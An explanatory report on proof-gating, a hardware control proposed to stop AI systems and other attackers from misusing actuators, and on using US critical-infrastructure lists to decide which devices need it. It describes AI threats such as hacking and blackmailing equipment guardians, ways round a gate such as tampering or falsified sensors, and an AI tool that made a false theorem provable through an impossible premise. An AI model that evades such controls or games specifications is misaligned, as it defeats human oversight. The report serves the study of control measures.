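# Using critical-infrastructure lists to decide which systems need proof-gating

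## Proof-gating and why it needs a list

Proof-gating is a proposed way to stop machines from carrying out harmful commands. A proof-gated machine contains secure hardware, called the proof gate, that lets the machine act only after checking a formal proof that the action meets a stated safety rule. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps written so fully that a computer can check each step. The gate screens commands to an actuator, a device such as a circuit breaker, valve or DNA synthesiser that turns a digital command into a physical change.

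There are far too many actuators to gate them all, so a law that required proof gates would need a gate list, a list of the devices or systems it covers. Governments already keep lists that look similar. They draw them up through designation regimes, which are legal procedures for naming sectors, companies or assets as critical and attaching duties or benefits to them. Someone drafting a gate list would naturally start from one of these existing lists. Whether that is wise depends on what a proof gate does and which harms it can prevent.

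### How a proof gate works

The proposal comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. They expect future AI systems to break into computers as well as the best human hackers do, and to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous equipment. They want a barrier that does not depend on outwitting such a system, so they rely on mathematical proof, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem provable.

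Tegmark and Omohundro's design combines software and hardware. Proof-carrying code is software that can produce, on demand, a proof that it meets a formal specification. George Necula introduced the idea in a 1998 thesis for modest purposes such as type safety, the guarantee that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Provably compliant hardware is a physical device that provably meets its own specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a graphics processor that won't run any code without a proof. Their "provable contract" is the proof gate itself, secure hardware that checks an action against the specification before the action happens. A "meta-contract" controls changes to the rules, for instance by fixing a voting procedure for amending them.

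A waterworks makes a simple example (the figures are invented for easy arithmetic). The works adds lye to drinking water to reduce its acidity. The lye tank holds 500 grams per litre, the dosing pump is the actuator, and the safety rule caps lye in the outgoing water at 0.05 grams per litre. A gated command would go through these steps:

1. Engineers write the rule in formal language, together with a model of the plant: lye per litre equals 500 times the pump rate, divided by the flow of water. They load both into the gate.
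2. A controller, which may be a person, an ordinary program or an AI system, proposes a command: run the pump at 0.8 litres a minute for an hour, and stop if the water flow drops below 10,000 litres a minute.
3. The controller, or another AI system working for it, looks for a proof that the command obeys the rule. Here the proof is short. Whenever the pump runs, the flow is at least 10,000, so the concentration is at most 500 × 0.8 ÷ 10,000, or 0.04 grams per litre.
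4. The controller sends the command and the proof to the gate, which checks the proof line by line. The rule may also demand a cryptographic signature from an authorised person.
5. If every line follows, the gate passes the command to the pump. Otherwise the pump does not move.

If an intruder with a stolen password asks for 2 litres a minute under the same conditions, that could put 0.1 grams in each litre, so no valid proof exists and the gate stays shut. The intruder would then have to break open the gate or falsify the flow sensor's readings. Tegmark and Omohundro propose guarding against a break-in with tamper sensors that trigger deletion of the gate's cryptographic keys. They suggest guarding against false readings with several sensors that must agree, though they count trustworthy sensors among the unsolved research problems.

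The scheme is practical only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If each symbol could take two values, a blind search for a 40-symbol proof would face about a trillion candidates, while two searches for 20-symbol halves would face about two million in total. Even so, until recently experts took years to produce long proofs. Checking a proof, by contrast, takes time proportional to its length, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a general-purpose checker written in only 300 lines of Python.

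Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its AI model Claude wrote a 13-million-line version in 11 days. No referee could read that much, but none has to, because a computer checks the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones and the model has to try again. A gate can therefore accept proofs from an AI system that nobody trusts.

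### What the proposers would gate first

Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. A terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and uses bots to spread its message online. If there were proof gates throughout, the design software would produce only designs proven safe for humans, data-centre chips would run only certified programs, and chip factories would sell only chips with these checks. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate, and the bots could not post without proof of being human.

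A sound gate on the synthesiser alone would stop this attack, unless the group could find a synthesiser without one. An attacker can pick the least protected machine that will do the job, so a list that covers only the largest or best-known laboratories might achieve very little.

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, which "we absolutely need to lock down". They would then move to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them, and the supply chains those factories depend on. Their separate reason for this second group is that whoever controls it can limit how fast frontier AI advances. Elsewhere they add advanced drone factories to the high-risk facilities, and they name DNA synthesisers, military drones and chip-making equipment as examples of sensitive devices that need gates.

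They are much vaguer about everything else. "Critical infrastructure needs to be PCH controlled by PCC," they write, meaning provably compliant hardware running proof-carrying code. They argue that an AI system that hacked such infrastructure could cause disaster, and that the infrastructure has a poor security record. They cite the claim that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. They do not explain how to choose which systems to secure first within critical infrastructure, which covers sixteen sectors in the United States alone. They would oblige makers of "sufficiently powerful" hardware to enforce proof checks, and they want specifications to be "risk-commensurate", but they set no threshold for either. They would accept very large costs, asking whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, but even with a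 budget of that size, some systems would have to come before others.

### The dispute over formal specification

The main objection to proof-gating concerns the safety rule rather than the proof. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs hold for systems of symbols, but the dangers are in the physical world, which nobody can fully describe in symbols. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land. An analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, which leaves about 80% outside any such proof.

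Biology is harder still. Dickson contends that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to set the simulation's starting conditions do not exist either. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that the missing microbiology amounts to "like a thousand years of progress", but welcomes formally verified software.

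Dickson also notes that even with a perfect specification, a buyer who has a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser may not know whether their machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. Checking this requires continual physical inspection.

In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro accepts most of these specific points but draws a different conclusion. Engineers can design both software and physical machines from the start so that a proof is possible, so they don't have to verify arbitrary programs, which nobody can do. Omohundro adds that the laws of physics governing everyday matter are known, that each engineering discipline has its own formal models and design rules, and that the aim is to secure infrastructure against attack.

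The appeal to physics does not help much, because knowing the laws that govern atoms does not tell anyone how a virus will behave in a lung. The point about design is stronger, and another commenter in that thread explains where it applies. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors at once in opposite directions, because that rule concerns the program's own behaviour, but it cannot carry a proof that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in another server, because that rule would have to describe every other system it might touch. A further reply to Dickson draws the same distinction in biology, noting that advocates have also proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, a far narrower claim than that all their output is harmless.

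Dickson's objection seems right about the 2023 paper's broadest promise, designs "provably safe for humans", but much weaker against rules about what a machine itself may do. The waterworks rule falls in between. Its arithmetic is certain, but it protects people only if the tank holds lye at the stated strength and the water mixes as the model assumes. Engineers have to determine separately for each machine whether a usable rule exists.

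### What proofs cost now

In 2023 the effort that proofs required was itself a serious objection. The standard example was seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code that took roughly 20 person-years to verify. The objection weakened with Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October. It describes a joint project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

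Many libraries come with a fuzz test, a small program that feeds the library random data to try to crash it. The project turned 239 of these existing tests into theorems stating that the test never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long. The theorems applied only to single-threaded programs on one family of chips, RISC-V, but a proof already exists for a complete program on the much more widely used x86 chips. Leip (2026) presented it on 30 October in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

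Lim, Tu and colleagues argue in *Pre-QED* (2026) that the difficulty has moved from how to prove to what to prove. They construct a library whose fuzz test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. The proof that this test never crashes is correct, but it does not cover a second read because the test never makes one. A user who reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file makes the library read 16 bytes past the end, which is a security flaw.

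Having an AI system write the specification as well does not yet solve this. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. The paper also describes an AI tool that was given a deliberately false statement to formalise, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise can never hold and the false statement becomes provable. Similarly, a safety rule that applied only under conditions that never occur would let every command through the gate.

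This probably means that the cost of proofs no longer does much to limit the length of a gate list. The list is limited by the number of people who can write and review a safety rule for each kind of device, and by the cost of secure hardware, which the software results don't affect. Each entry takes more of these people's time and adds to the hardware cost.

### Harm from loss and harm from misuse

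Existing lists of critical infrastructure were built around a different danger, that a vital system would be disabled or destroyed. The basic American definition, which dates from 2001 and is still in use, is in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*. It covers any physical or virtual system that is vital enough for its "incapacity or destruction" to do crippling damage to the country's security, economy, public health or safety. The same section makes it national policy that any disruption be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and minimally harmful. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists defining and identifying such infrastructure among the areas of enduring concern.

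That definition is based on harm from loss, which is the damage done when a system stops working. A proof gate addresses harm from misuse, the damage done when a working system carries out a harmful command. Both are possible at the waterworks. The town would lose its treated water if the pumps failed, and its water could be poisoned with lye if the dosing pump carried out the wrong command.

In some systems misuse leads directly to loss, as when a malicious command wrecks equipment that a power grid depends on. A list of systems whose loss would do serious harm may well include the right site in those cases. Other systems are dangerous if misused even though a country could manage without them. If every DNA synthesiser in a country broke down, research would suffer but the country would carry on, so the machines would hardly count as vital under the 2001 wording. Yet someone who wanted to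 do harm might use a single working synthesiser to help start an epidemic.

Gates can also add to harm from loss. A gate that wrongly blocks a command, or erases its keys after a false tamper alarm, stops the machine just as a breakdown would. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that hardware which disables itself under attack gives an adversary a way to shut down a service. A faulty gate would therefore do the most damage in the systems whose loss would be most harmful, which are the ones that existing lists pick out.

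### Five questions for judging a list

Anyone thinking of using an existing list as the template for a gate list can put five questions to it.

1. Does it name devices? Engineers fit a gate to a particular pump or synthesiser. An entry that names a sector or a company leaves them to guess which one.
2. Does it count misuse? A list that measures only harm from loss can leave out a machine that is dangerous precisely when it works.
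3. Does it resist pressure? Gates cost money and slow down work, so owners will lobby to stay off the list, and where listing brings benefits some will lobby to get on.
4. Does it keep up? Three years after Tegmark and Omohundro described automated proof as a hope, AI systems were writing proofs by the million lines. The machines worth gating may change as quickly.
5. Does it bind anyone? Some lists carry enforceable duties and others only guide planning. A gate requirement needs legal force and, if Dickson is right about inspection, people with the right to open the machine and look.

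## Choosing what to list: sectors, functions, companies or devices

Whoever drafts a gate list has to decide whether its entries will be sectors of the economy, functions such as supplying water, sites, companies or types of device. US officials have tried most of these since the late 1990s and have changed their minds more than once.

### Sectors

US policy divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, still lists all sixteen in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026). Each sector has a lead federal agency, called its sector risk management agency. Presidential directives created the role, and Congress put it into law in the defence act for 2021, according to CISA's *Section 9002 NDAA Report* (2023).

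CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. DHS, acting through CISA, leads or co-leads ten of the sixteen sectors. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress, gives this division of work:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| DHS | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
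| DHS and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS and the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
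| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

The sectors are very large. The energy sector includes oil and gas as well as electricity, the commercial facilities sector includes shops and hotels, and the government sector has nearly 900,000 buildings and other structures.

The legal duties that come with a sector label fall mostly on the lead agency. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the agency has to assess the sector's risks, help DHS with national risk assessments and send CISA information every year. A company acquires few duties, if any, merely by being in a sector. The Congressional Research Service describes the sectors as a framework for voluntary partnerships with owners and operators who identify themselves as members.

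Particular regulators impose binding duties under other laws. In its 2026 report, GAO counted 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements, from 37 agencies. Of these, 22 were specific to transport, 19 to energy, 19 to finance, and one to food and agriculture. GAO listed none specific to seven of the sixteen sectors, including water and chemicals. However, four regulations apply to every sector, and GAO's keyword search may have missed some. So a company's membership in a critical sector is very weak evidence that anyone can order it to secure its machines.

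Some binding powers don't use the sector list. For example, the Secretary of Energy can order operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid emergency, and the statute that grants this power has its own definition of critical electric infrastructure.

A label can gain legal force if a later rule uses it. In March 2020 CISA issued guidelines on which infrastructure workers states might exempt from pandemic closures. CISA called the guidelines advisory, but some states wrote them into their closure policies, which gave them legal status in those states. According to the Congressional Research Service, state and local authorities then had to decide whether companies that claimed to be critical qualified.

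CISA's proposed rule on reporting cyberattacks, issued in 2024 and still not final in July 2026, would leave more of the sorting to companies, with each deciding which sector most closely matches its business. That may work for a reporting duty, but a company facing the cost of a proof gate would have a much stronger reason to conclude that it belonged to no critical sector.

The critical-infrastructure label has also given companies a formal role in discussions with government. From 2006, each sector had a council of government agencies and a council of owners and operators, under an umbrella body called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Its legal status exempted members from the usual rules on open meetings, so they could discuss weaknesses in private. The Department of Homeland Security ended the advisory council in March 2025, along with the department's Artificial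 Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The sector partnerships could continue, but without that protection. Owners and operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to federal threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

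DHS established a replacement on 1 July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and appoints its members. It has councils for sectors, cross-sector problems, industries and regions, and it too is exempt from the law on open advisory meetings. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports that it will initially run for two years and that the Secretary of Homeland Security may extend it.

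The new councils only advise, but they could help someone drafting a gate list, because owners know far better than officials which of their machines could do damage and are unlikely to say so in public.

### Functions

In 2019 CISA published a list based on functions rather than sectors. Its 55 National Critical Functions are things government and private companies do that the country cannot safely go without. CISA grouped them under four verbs: "connect" (9), "distribute" (9), "manage" (24) and "supply" (13). CISA officials told GAO that they wanted to see how the failure of a system, component or technology might cascade across the sixteen sectors. Such effects are hard to see when each lead agency studies its own sector.

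CISA's definition of a critical function refers to its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". This is somewhat closer to covering harm from misuse than the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, because a function can be corrupted while all its equipment is running.

A function is too abstract to protect directly, so CISA began breaking each one down. "Supply water" divides into systems, such as public water systems, and then into assets, such as water treatment plants. Anyone writing a gate list would have to continue from the plant to its chemical dosing equipment, and then to the pump that a gate would control.

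GAO interviewed federal officials, state officials, industry representatives and CISA's regional advisers about the framework, concentrating on energy, water, critical manufacturing and information technology. Most interviewees had taken no part in the framework, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals. They could not tell how it related to setting priorities, how it affected their planning or where their own organisations fitted in. GAO notes that its sample does not represent all sixteen sectors.

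CISA officials replied that people with local operational jobs were the least likely to know the functions, because CISA meant the framework for analysing national and cross-sector risk. CISA had used it, for instance, to study how COVID-19 affected infrastructure. This is a fair defence of the framework for its original purpose, but it is also a good reason not to copy it for a gate list, since people with local operational jobs would have to fit the gates.

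GAO also found that no available document explained what the framework was supposed to achieve and how, a weakness CISA could fix more easily. DHS agreed to write the document and to involve outside organisations in developing the functions further.

### Assets or functions

The list of functions was partly a reaction against lists of assets, meaning particular sites and systems such as dams or refineries. The Congressional Research Service explains the reasoning behind each approach in its March 2026 report.

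Listing individual assets follows from the 2001 definition. If losing some sites would do far more damage than losing others, a government with limited money should find those sites and harden them, and officials can use a list of assets to see where to go. But the early federal surveys were inconsistent, partly because nobody had defined what counted as a single asset. San Francisco listed its whole light-rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually.

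Function-based listing starts from the service people need. Planners study how systems depend on one another, then add spare capacity, contingency plans and common standards so that losing any one asset matters less. In 2006 a task force advising DHS called the existing emphasis on protecting assets "brittle", because nobody can protect every target and attackers can find ways past the defences. In the Second World War, Allied planners had struggled to identify the critical points in the Axis economies, and even successful bombing raids often achieved less than they hoped because those economies adapted.

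Another argument for listing functions is that an asset's importance depends on circumstances. In January 2019, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan on the coldest day of the year. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. The same fire in July would probably have mattered only locally. A list that ranked sites by size might well have left this one out.

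The weakness of the function approach is that almost anything can matter to some function in some emergency. One federal database in this tradition includes truck-driving schools and cruise-ship terminals.

A proof gate fits the asset approach because it hardens one particular machine. The main argument for listing functions is also much weaker when the danger is misuse. Spare capacity reduces harm from loss, since a town with two waterworks can cope if one fails. But it doesn't reduce harm from misuse and may increase it, because an intruder has two dosing pumps to choose from. Each duplicate machine therefore needs its own gate.

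Functions may still be a good way to find the machines. An analyst who broke "supply water" into smaller functions, and asked at each level which commands could make the service dangerous, would reach the dosing pump. They might never look inside the plant if they instead ranked waterworks by how many people would go without water.

Federal policy has not settled on either approach. A 2003 directive told agencies to identify critical assets, and its 2013 successor dropped that requirement in favour of resilience. In April 2024 the Biden administration replaced the 2013 directive with National Security Memorandum 22, which again emphasises assets. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) notes that the memorandum does not mention the 55 functions.

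### Companies

Memorandum 22 also directed CISA to list Systemically Important Entities, the companies and other organisations that own or control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading national damage. The lead agencies would name the priority assets in their sectors, and CISA would use those and other information to compile the list. The memorandum set no deadline for the list and no standard measure for choosing the assets.

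The idea went back to Section 9 of Executive Order 13636 of 2013, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify every year the infrastructure at greatest risk from cyberattack. The result was a list of firms. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the agency expected the new list to satisfy the old order as well. The same page describes Systemically Important Entities as critical infrastructure, whereas the memorandum defines them as organisations. Someone who has to install equipment needs to know whether the list refers to a company or its power station.

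The government would not publish the list. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* (2024), said that listed firms would get priority for government information and technical help, and could probably expect more regulation. The memorandum said that the list should guide the use of "adequate risk management requirements" but left those requirements to the agencies.

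The status of Memorandum 22 is unsettled. An executive order of March 2025 called for a review of all critical-infrastructure policies, and JD Supra's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* gives the deadline as 15 September 2025. CISA officials told GAO that the executive branch had paused activities under the memorandum until the review ended. In June 2026 the review was still under way, and the memorandum was no longer on the White House website. Nothing had changed by August, according to a later GAO report quoted in a blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026).

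As far as the public record shows, nobody has repealed the memorandum, but the work it ordered has stopped. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2024 that a new administration could rescind or change it without asking Congress. Owners would have little reason to buy expensive hardware to comply with a document that can be changed so easily, so a gate list probably needs to be backed by statute.

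CISA has since picked companies by another route. On 17 November 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, said it had identified about 100 for talks on hardening their systems. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, describes how it chose them:

1. An intergovernmental Homeland Defense Working Group identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence.
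2. CISA compared these with five to six years of intelligence about what hostile hackers seemed to value, such as the networks where they had gained a foothold in advance and the targets of their research spending.
3. Companies that appeared on both lists became the first round, and CISA brought in the lead agencies for their sectors.

So far the companies have talked with CISA, and many of these talks have included assessments of how the companies would isolate their systems and recover after an attack. Starks reports no obligation for a company to act on the results.

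The intelligence step improves on lists based only on consequences because it accounts for what attackers want. But it would be a risky filter for a gate list, because it drops vital companies that hackers have so far ignored and relies on known adversaries' past behavior. Tegmark and Omohundro were worried about AI systems and small terrorist groups, which may have no track record.

Andersen also said that CISA needs to talk to more than the 100 companies, because they depend on so many others. If a port is important, CISA has to speak to its operator and to the firms that supply its electricity and telecommunications. These dependencies are a serious difficulty for anyone trying to keep the port open, but they matter less for a proof gate. A gate on one of the port's cranes would check each command at the crane, whichever company's network carried it.

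### What a power company's engineer would learn

Suppose a power company owns two generating plants, forty substations and the electricity meters in half a million homes. Its engineer receives the new gate list and has to start work. How much the engineer learns from the list depends on whether its entries are sectors, functions, companies or devices.

| Unit | The entry | What the engineer learns | What the engineer still has to find out |
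|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Energy | The Department of Energy is the lead agency | Whether the company has to do anything |
| Function | Transmit electricity | The high-voltage network matters more than the billing office | Which sites and machines the function depends on |
| Company | The company's name | The company has to comply | Which of its many thousands of devices need gates |
| Asset | One named substation | Which site to visit | Which of the breakers, transformers and controllers there need gates |
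| Device | Any controller that can close a generator's circuit breaker on a remote command | Where the gate goes and which command it checks | The exact safety rule |

Only the device entry is specific enough to act on. Closing the breaker connects the generator to the grid, and if their alternating voltages are out of step at that moment, the jolt can damage the generator. A sensible safety rule would let the breaker close only when the voltages are nearly in step, which instruments on either side of the breaker can measure. The engineer would put the gate between the controller and the breaker.

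A device entry can also exclude commands that should not wait for a proof. When a line short-circuits, protective equipment automatically opens the breaker within a fraction of a second. A gate that delayed this could let the fault destroy the equipment the gate was meant to protect. An entry for the whole substation would not show the engineer which commands to exempt.

Describing devices by what they can do would include machines that other lists omit. Suppose the company's meters have switches that can cut off homes remotely. No single meter is critical, and a list of important substations would leave them all out, but one malicious command to every meter would black out half a million homes. An entry for any system that can disconnect large numbers of customers at once would cover the computer that sends the command. Unlike a list of model numbers, this entry would still apply after the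 company changed its supplier.

A law that lists devices would still have to place the duty on a person or company, because only they can be fined. The simplest wording is probably that whoever operates a device of a listed type must fit a gate to it. A company could then check its equipment to find out whether the law covers it, and an inspector could check the same equipment.

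## Setting the bar by consequence: the US lists of vital assets

An entry such as "any controller that can close a generator's circuit breaker" would cover both the controller in a large power station and the one on a hospital's backup generator. Few people would want to pay for gates on both, so a gate list also needs a bar for inclusion. An obvious choice is a consequence threshold, which lists a system if its failure would cause more than a set amount of harm. Since 2003, the United States has listed individual assets by the harm their loss would cause, but most of the officials auditors interviewed about the current list doubted that it was very useful.

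### The National Asset Database

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made its first list in 2003, as the war in Iraq began. It picked 160 sites where an attack could kill many people or do catastrophic economic damage, and asked state governors to protect them. Congress wanted a list in order of priority. Later that year, DHS expanded its list to 1,849 sites and also asked state and local governments for their lists. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006), the total reached 28,368 by February 2004 and 77,069 by January 2006.

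DHS's National Asset Database included nuclear power plants and dams, but also 1,305 casinos, 163 water parks and 127 petrol stations. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2007 that the database also listed petting zoos, a casket company and the Mule Day Parade in Columbia, Tennessee. It also had large gaps. It listed only 127 of the country's roughly 167,000 petrol stations, and 140 of the 250,000 defence firms that DHS estimated the country had.

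Vague instructions caused much of the trouble. Under the first request, states were to consider anything whose loss would be catastrophic in lives or money, with little other guidance. The second request, in July 2004, included some numerical thresholds. A refinery was nationally significant if it could process more than 225,000 barrels a day, and a commercial centre was nationally significant if its loss could cost $10 billion or if it held more than 35,000 people. These are among the few public numerical thresholds from any of the US asset lists. However, DHS also let states submit other assets, and it accepted every one. In the finished database, 11,018 entries were labelled nationally significant, 32,631 were labelled not nationally significant, and the rest were undecided.

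States had no common unit for listing assets, so New York's subway had 739 entries and the San Francisco Bay Area's whole rail system had one. Indiana had more than 8,000 entries, more than New York, Texas or California. The number of entries therefore reflected the habits of state officials more than risk. The choice of unit also affects which assets meet a threshold, because losing an entire rail system might conceivably cost $10 billion, but losing one station almost certainly would not.

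DHS replied that critics had misunderstood the database. It was an inventory from which officials could draw shorter lists, and DHS already had a separate list of about 2,200 critical assets. Robert Stephan, the assistant secretary in charge, said that if al-Qaeda attacked a dozen shops in a convenience-store chain on the same day, officials would need to know where the other shops were.

The Congressional Research Service objected that it isn't necessary to record every petrol station to know that losing one would hardly matter. That is true of one station, but Stephan's example was the loss of a dozen shops together, and later lists did not solve that problem either.

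An entry in the database placed no legal duty on the owner, so a mistaken entry did not require the owner to spend anything. The Congressional Research Service warned that mistakes would matter much more if the database became a basis for regulation. If a list determined which systems need proof-gating, a mistaken entry like the petting zoo would require its owner to buy secure hardware.

### How the Prioritization Program works

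In 2007 Congress put the database into law and told DHS to draw a second, classified list from it. This list would contain the systems and assets whose destruction or disruption would have catastrophic national or regional effects. DHS produces it through the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which it had started in 2006 and which CISA now runs. GAO's 2013 review describes the yearly cycle:

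1. DHS sends guidance to state homeland security offices and to the lead federal agency for each sector.
2. These offices and agencies nominate assets. Each nomination needs a realistic scenario, such as a terrorist attack or a hurricane, and an estimate of the harm.
3. DHS compares each nomination with its thresholds and explains any rejection.
4. The nominators can send more evidence and ask DHS to reconsider.
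5. DHS issues the final list to its state and federal partners.

Taking part is voluntary, and owners have no formal role. An asset normally has to pass the threshold for at least two of four kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | People killed immediately, as a direct result | Injuries, and illnesses that prove fatal later |
| Economic loss | Direct and indirect costs in the first year, including replacement and clean-up | A money value for lives lost |
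| Mass evacuation | Residents leaving a large part of a city for a long time because the infrastructure has gone | Commuters and tourists, or an evacuation due to the nature of the event itself |
| National security | Severe damage to the country's national security capabilities | No exclusions given |

The list has two levels. DHS set the Level 1 thresholds to find assets whose loss would be comparable to the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Hurricane Katrina. Level 2 has lower thresholds for deaths, cost and evacuation, but the same national security test. The threshold values are "for official use only". According to GAO's 2022 review, the list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 at Level 1 and 1,316 at Level 2.

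Counting only immediate deaths would be a serious defect in a gate list. If someone misused a DNA synthesiser to start an epidemic, the victims would die over weeks or months, and few if any of those deaths would count. CISA applies this test in practice, and its reasons for rejecting nominations have included a lack of evidence that the deaths would be "prompt".

### What happened when DHS changed the criteria

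For its 2013 review, GAO compared the lists for fiscal years 2007 to 2012. It also interviewed federal officials responsible for 8 of the 18 sectors that existed then, homeland security officials from 15 states, and 9 of the 91 advisers DHS had stationed around the country.

Until 2009, DHS applied consequence thresholds only to Level 1 assets. It selected Level 2 assets by capacity, such as the number of people in an office building or the number served by a water utility. Capacity is easy to measure, but DHS could not use it to compare a building's occupants with a refinery's capacity in barrels. In 2009 DHS adopted consequence thresholds for Level 2 too, so it could rank assets from different sectors on the same scale.

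The list shrank from more than 3,000 entries in fiscal 2009 to fewer than 2,000 in fiscal 2011. DHS never approved the list for the year in between. The mix of sectors also changed sharply:

| Share of the list | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 18.3% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Transportation | 19.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Dams | 10.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Chemical | 7.2% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Defense industrial base | 8.3% | 20.4% | 21.1% |
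| Agriculture and food | 1.5% | 7.3% | 10.7% |

The number of energy entries fell from more than 500 to fewer than 60 in two years, though the country depended on power stations and refineries as much as before. Part of the fall was probably due to a change of format, because DHS had begun to group linked sites into single entries and name their members on a separate list. But much of it must reflect the new criteria. Two reasonable ways of setting a consequence threshold produced very different lists, so it would be a mistake to assume that such a threshold simply identifies the important assets.

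DHS soon had to make exceptions. A collapse of the financial system would pass only one of the four tests, because it would kill few people at once and would not empty any cities. DHS therefore began to list assets that met only the Level 1 threshold for economic loss. It also listed any asset that had received a specific and credible threat. These two changes had added about 60 entries by fiscal 2012.

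Farms needed their own exception. Losing one farm would do little damage to the country, but a single animal deliberately infected with foot-and-mouth disease could start an outbreak. A 2001 outbreak in the United Kingdom led to the slaughter of millions of animals and cost at least $14.7 billion. This kind of harm is closer to harm from misuse than to harm from loss. The standard thresholds could not capture it, so in 2010 DHS wrote special criteria for agriculture and food. The sector's entries more than doubled, but they varied so much from year to year that DHS was soon reconsidering the criteria.

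GAO pointed out that each exception made it harder to compare sectors, though making them comparable had been a main reason for the 2009 change. The changes could also affect people who had no say in them, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the number of listed assets in a formula for allocating security grants. When GAO randomly raised or lowered each city's Level 2 count by up to two assets and reran the formula, the risk rankings changed for 5 of the 31 cities that received grants.

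The list also made it hard to check whether anyone had visited its sites. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an earlier GAO attempt to match the list with DHS's records of 2,195 security surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments. Because the two databases were inconsistent, GAO could tie only 135 surveys and 44 assessments to high-priority sites, with another 106 surveys and 23 assessments as possible matches. DHS began giving every entry a unique number with the fiscal 2012 list. A gate list would need such numbers from the start so that an inspector could show which machines had working gates.

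### Why states stopped sending updates

GAO reviewed the programme again in 2022, in the same review that covered CISA's 55 functions. It examined the lists from fiscal 2017 to May 2021 and asked the same interviewees about them. At most 14 of the 56 states and territories sent nominations or updates in any year. The yearly figures were 10, 6, 11, 1 and 14. The figure of 1 was for fiscal 2020, when DHS did not ask for any.

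The 2009 change had made it harder for states to take part. In the 2013 review, officials from 13 of the 15 states called nominating an asset moderately or very difficult. Five of those states lacked the people or money to build scenarios and analyse their economic effects, and two states planned to stop nominating altogether. Between fiscal 2018 and May 2021, states nominated 421 assets, but the list grew by only 38. CISA rejected most of the nominations, often because it wanted more documentation of costs or evacuation times.

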